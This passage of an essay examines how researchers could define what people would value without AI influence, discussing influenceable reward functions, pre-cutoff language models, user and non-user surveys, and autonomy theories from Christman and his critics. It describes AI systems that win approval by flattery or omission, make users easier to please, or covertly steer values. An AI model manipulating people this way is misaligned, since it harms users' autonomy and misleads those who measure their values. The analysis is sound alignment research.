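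Some values also depend on factual beliefs. Suppose a man puts security above freedom because he thinks crime is rising. A chatbot convinces him that it is falling, and he comes to care more about freedom. Carroll and colleagues, in their work on influenceable reward functions, would count this as a change in what an AI is supposed to serve, because they include beliefs and emotions in the "cognitive state" from which a person evaluates the AI's actions. The man's old ranking is the better guide if the chatbot lied, but if it told the truth, going back to the baseline would restore his mistake. A person would therefore not always prefer her baseline without AI.

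Finally, AIs could increasingly be the ones finding out what people value. A short conversation with a chatbot that recommended nothing shifted people's priorities for a few minutes. If an AI interviewer held a conversation like that before asking its questions, the survey would record the shift as part of the baseline. Training could make this worse. Carroll and colleagues point out that developers who reward a model for answers people approve of may also reward it for winning that approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

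Interpreting the answers is also difficult. Respondents in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) often attached conditions to their wishes, such as wanting an AI never to sound human unless someone asks it to. An AI that summarized thousands of such answers would have to decide which conditions to keep. If it consistently dropped one kind, the recorded values would change even though nobody's actual values had. Researchers could check for this by having people conduct and code some of the interviews, but only if they could trust those people not to use an AI to do the work.

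### A record from before AI

Researchers could address some of these difficulties by using what people said before AI could have influenced them, such as their answers to surveys in 2010. Large surveys have asked about values for decades. Memory is a poor substitute for these records. People tend to believe that earlier generations were kinder and more honest, although surveys taken at the time show little decline, so someone in 2040 trying to recall the values of 2020 might well idealize them.

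The record needs to cover the right people and questions, and it has no answers to questions that nobody had thought to ask. Language models might help with this. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a report on models trained on old Polish texts, describes several families of models trained only on material published before a certain date. One family has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. A researcher could put a new question to the 2021 version, whose training data includes nothing written by ChatGPT.

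Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, tried something similar with a model trained only on text from before 1930, which could answer questions that nobody had asked people in 1930. They had 240 participants talk with either this model or a current one, then predict how it would judge morally contested situations. Talking with the pre-1930 model made participants less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral.

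Yakura and colleagues do not treat the model's answers as evidence of what people believed in 1930. They warn that the date limit has to hold for the finished system, not only for the text it first learned from. Developers usually train a model further so that it can hold a conversation, and if they use recent dialogues for this, they may introduce recent values. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1930 is worse, because its answers can still reflect later events.

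*Chronologic* (2026) notes a second problem, which is that written records are a biased sample of the past and a model may understate the differences between the people who wrote them. A model of 2021 would mostly reflect people who wrote a lot in public, so it would leave out much of what Rosa's grandmother cared about.

The most serious weakness of any record of people's views is that it stays fixed while those views change. An AI that still followed Americans' 1996 views on same-sex marriage in 2015 would have been acting on a position most people no longer held, and conversational AI had nothing to do with that change. If views shifted as much between 2022 and 2041, comparing them with the record would show the shift but not how much of it was due to AI.

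### People who do not use AI

A comparison group can account for changes that would have happened anyway. If users and non-users both become ten points more tolerant, AI probably isn't the reason, but if only users do, it might be. This comparison requires non-users who resemble the users in every other way that matters and whom AI doesn't influence indirectly.

Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가*, discusses a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in the United States, 51 per cent of whom never used chatbots. These non-users are far from representative of the population, since 77 per cent of people aged 65 and over were non-users, compared with 34 per cent of those under 30.

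Comparing the values of AI users and non-users could be misleading because the two groups differ in age. Suppose AI has changed nobody's values, and young people average 60 out of 100 on openness to change while old people average 40. Take 100 people from each age group. At Pew's usage rates, the users are 66 young people and 23 old ones, and they average 55. The non-users are 34 young people and 77 old ones, and they average 46. Users look nine points more open to change, entirely because of their age.

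Researchers can correct for age by comparing people born in the same year, but correcting for whatever made some of them avoid AI is much harder. *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason. A 25-year-old with no interest in chatbots probably differed from her friends in other ways before chatbots existed.

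AI also reaches people who don't use chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 60 per cent of adults read the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Only 49 per cent use chatbots, so at least 11 per cent of adults, or more than a fifth of non-users, read the summaries without using chatbots. Other non-users hear AI's arguments from friends, or read articles that an AI helped to write. If users pass on half of any change in their values to the non-users around them, comparing the two groups will show only half of that change.

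The group of people who don't use AI is probably shrinking, although surveys disagree about its size. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65 per cent of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025. Random assignment would solve the problem of self-selection into AI use, and researchers have maintained it for eight weeks. People are unlikely to agree to a study that keeps randomly chosen children away from AI until they are thirty, and those children would still be exposed to it through their classmates.

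### Values a person would not have resisted

Philosophers who write about autonomy have long faced a version of this problem, because if people govern themselves only when no one else has influenced their values, nobody does. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the observation that no person is self-made. He proposes that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

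The viewer whose recommender gave her a taste for short clips probably fails this test, because she would have objected if someone had shown her, month by month, what the software was doing. If a friend had won her over to short films by lending her good ones, she would not have minded watching the whole process. The test depends on whether she would have accepted how she acquired the taste, since it is equally strong in both cases and came from an outside influence in both.

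Christman's test suits a world full of AI better than the other two baselines do, because it can apply to someone who has never lived without AI. A student whose AI tutor taught her to care about evidence may well have followed every step of the teaching and welcomed it. The test also makes resistance more useful for alignment. Step 3 infers where a person's value came from by watching her resist *new* influences, while Christman asks whether she would have resisted the influence that gave her the value.

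Teng and colleagues could have told participants that the chatbot had instructions to change their moral ratings, shown them how it had done so, and asked whether they stood by the new ratings. Costello and colleagues came close to this test when they corrected an AI's false claims, and people apparently did not want to keep a belief once they knew that it rested on those claims. But warning people that an AI would try to persuade them did not stop them from changing their minds.

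Something similar is already applied to real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots may disempower their users, has rules for deciding when an AI has distorted someone's values. A user who considers the AI's view and feels that her conclusion represents her does not count as a case, even if she has changed her position. A user who regrets an action only because it turned out badly does not count either. But the rules depend on what users write, and a user who had not noticed an AI changing her would have no reason to write that anything was wrong. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 22 per cent of users said that they had felt manipulated by a chatbot, a figure that excludes any who were manipulated without noticing.

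### Problems with asking people to reflect

The original test looks only at how a desire began. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, objects with the case of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study the experience. She attends to the process and doesn't resist it, so her craving passes the test. Later she decides that the experiment is too dangerous and finds that she can't stop. By then she plainly doesn't control the craving. Mele adds a requirement that the person must either be able to get rid of the desire or not rationally judge it best to do so. Someone who happily chose an AI companion and now wishes she could give it up would be in Alice's position.

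Christman has since changed the test. In a 2009 version, which Quante (2012) quotes in *Autonomous by default*, the test is whether the person would feel alienated from a value if she now reflected on how it arose. She is alienated if she feels and judges that the value can't belong in an acceptable story of her own life. This handles Alice's case, but the test now depends on the person's present attitude rather than her past one, and the person judging is a product of the influence.

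*Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) describes "psychological twins", two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. Because their minds are the same, the twins will respond to any reflection in the same way, even if both think about the brainwashing, so a test that relies on how people respond now can't tell them apart. Rosa at 66 with a weight of 10 could likewise be the product of her family or of her assistant. If the assistant had also taught her to approve of how assistants teach, she would endorse the result.

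The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes how someone who manipulates a person's desires may also taint her judgements about those desires. Checking these judgements against higher ones raises the same doubt. Christman tries to stop this regress by requiring that nothing distort the person's reflection, but in practice someone has to decide what counts as distortion. It is also unclear how to apply his original test to a six-year-old in a Nazi classroom, because a child able to reflect rationally on her lessons might have resisted them but would have been a very different child.

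Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, admits that tests that rely on reflection seem to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, and that reflecting on a commitment may disturb it. This fits the experiments in which people rated helpfulness differently after just listing reasons for and against it. People may also increasingly reflect with an AI. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39 per cent of users said they were coming to depend too much on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves.

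Quante criticizes the revised test for ruling out too little, since it seems to exclude only values that a person would feel deeply alienated from. He would treat people's values as their own by default and leave it to others to challenge particular ones. This seems the most workable approach for AI. Nobody would have to prove that Rosa's respect for tradition is really hers, but evidence that an assistant had lied to her about it or covertly steered her towards it would be a reason to stop relying on that value.

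Asking people beforehand would also avoid part of the problem with the twins. Before Rosa starts to use an assistant, she can say which kinds of influence she would accept. Many people have views about this. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions or worried about bias. If Rosa told her assistant to argue with her openly but never to choose her reading in order to change her, she would leave a standard that later influence could not rewrite. She might still have good reason to change that standard after ten years, and then it would be hard to know whether to follow the old instruction or the new one.

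### What a designer could do with a baseline

Carroll and colleagues show that even if designers knew exactly what a person would have valued without AI, an AI could serve those values perfectly and still change her for the worse. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would never pursue this on his own. His AI assistant could motivate him to, so an AI that serves the values he has without its influence will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because every year of poetry is a success by his original values.

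They compare eight targets for an AI whose user can change, and find a weakness in each.

| What training rewards the AI for satisfying | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Her preferences at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Her preferences at the start | She may get stuck with them, or end up like Derek |
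| The preferences she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and Derek still becomes a poet |
| Her preferences at each moment, with a ban on altering their natural course | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Only her immediate reaction | The AI may offer clickbait that costs it her trust later |
| One set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still change her |
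| Every set of preferences she could come to have | Often the only acceptable action is to do nothing |

The last target is their own proposal, which allows the AI to influence a person only if every version of her that could result would be at least as satisfied as if the AI had done nothing. A language tutor might pass if the student would be glad of the lessons both before and after them. An AI could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but the original Bob objects to any such influence, so the AI has to leave him alone. This protects him without anyone having to decide which Bob is right, but it would also prevent an AI from talking a committed conspiracy theorist out of his beliefs if he objected.

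Carroll and colleagues describe a choice that an AI's designers face even if they know all of a person's possible preferences and how each arises, so more data on what people value would not remove it. The designers can restrict the AI to help that is unambiguously welcome and lose much of what it could do, or they can judge for themselves which influences are acceptable and risk being wrong. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people's changing moral choices. An AI should give someone's recent answers more weight if she has formed a better-considered view, but discount the changes if her answers merely fluctuate. The answers alone may look the same in both cases, so the designers need to know what caused the change.

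Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far and how fast an AI may change people, which would at least contain the damage from a wrong judgement. Limiting speed requires little knowledge of the baseline. Lersch found that people's answers drifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, so last month's average is a good estimate of what this month's would have been without AI. A sudden jump among users of one assistant would stand out, unless some event in the news explained it. But a gradual shift of 0.05 standard deviations a year would barely show up in any annual survey, and after ten years it would add up to half a standard deviation, about seven times the usual drift. To catch that, designers would also need to limit the total change, which would require knowing where people would have been after ten years without the assistant.
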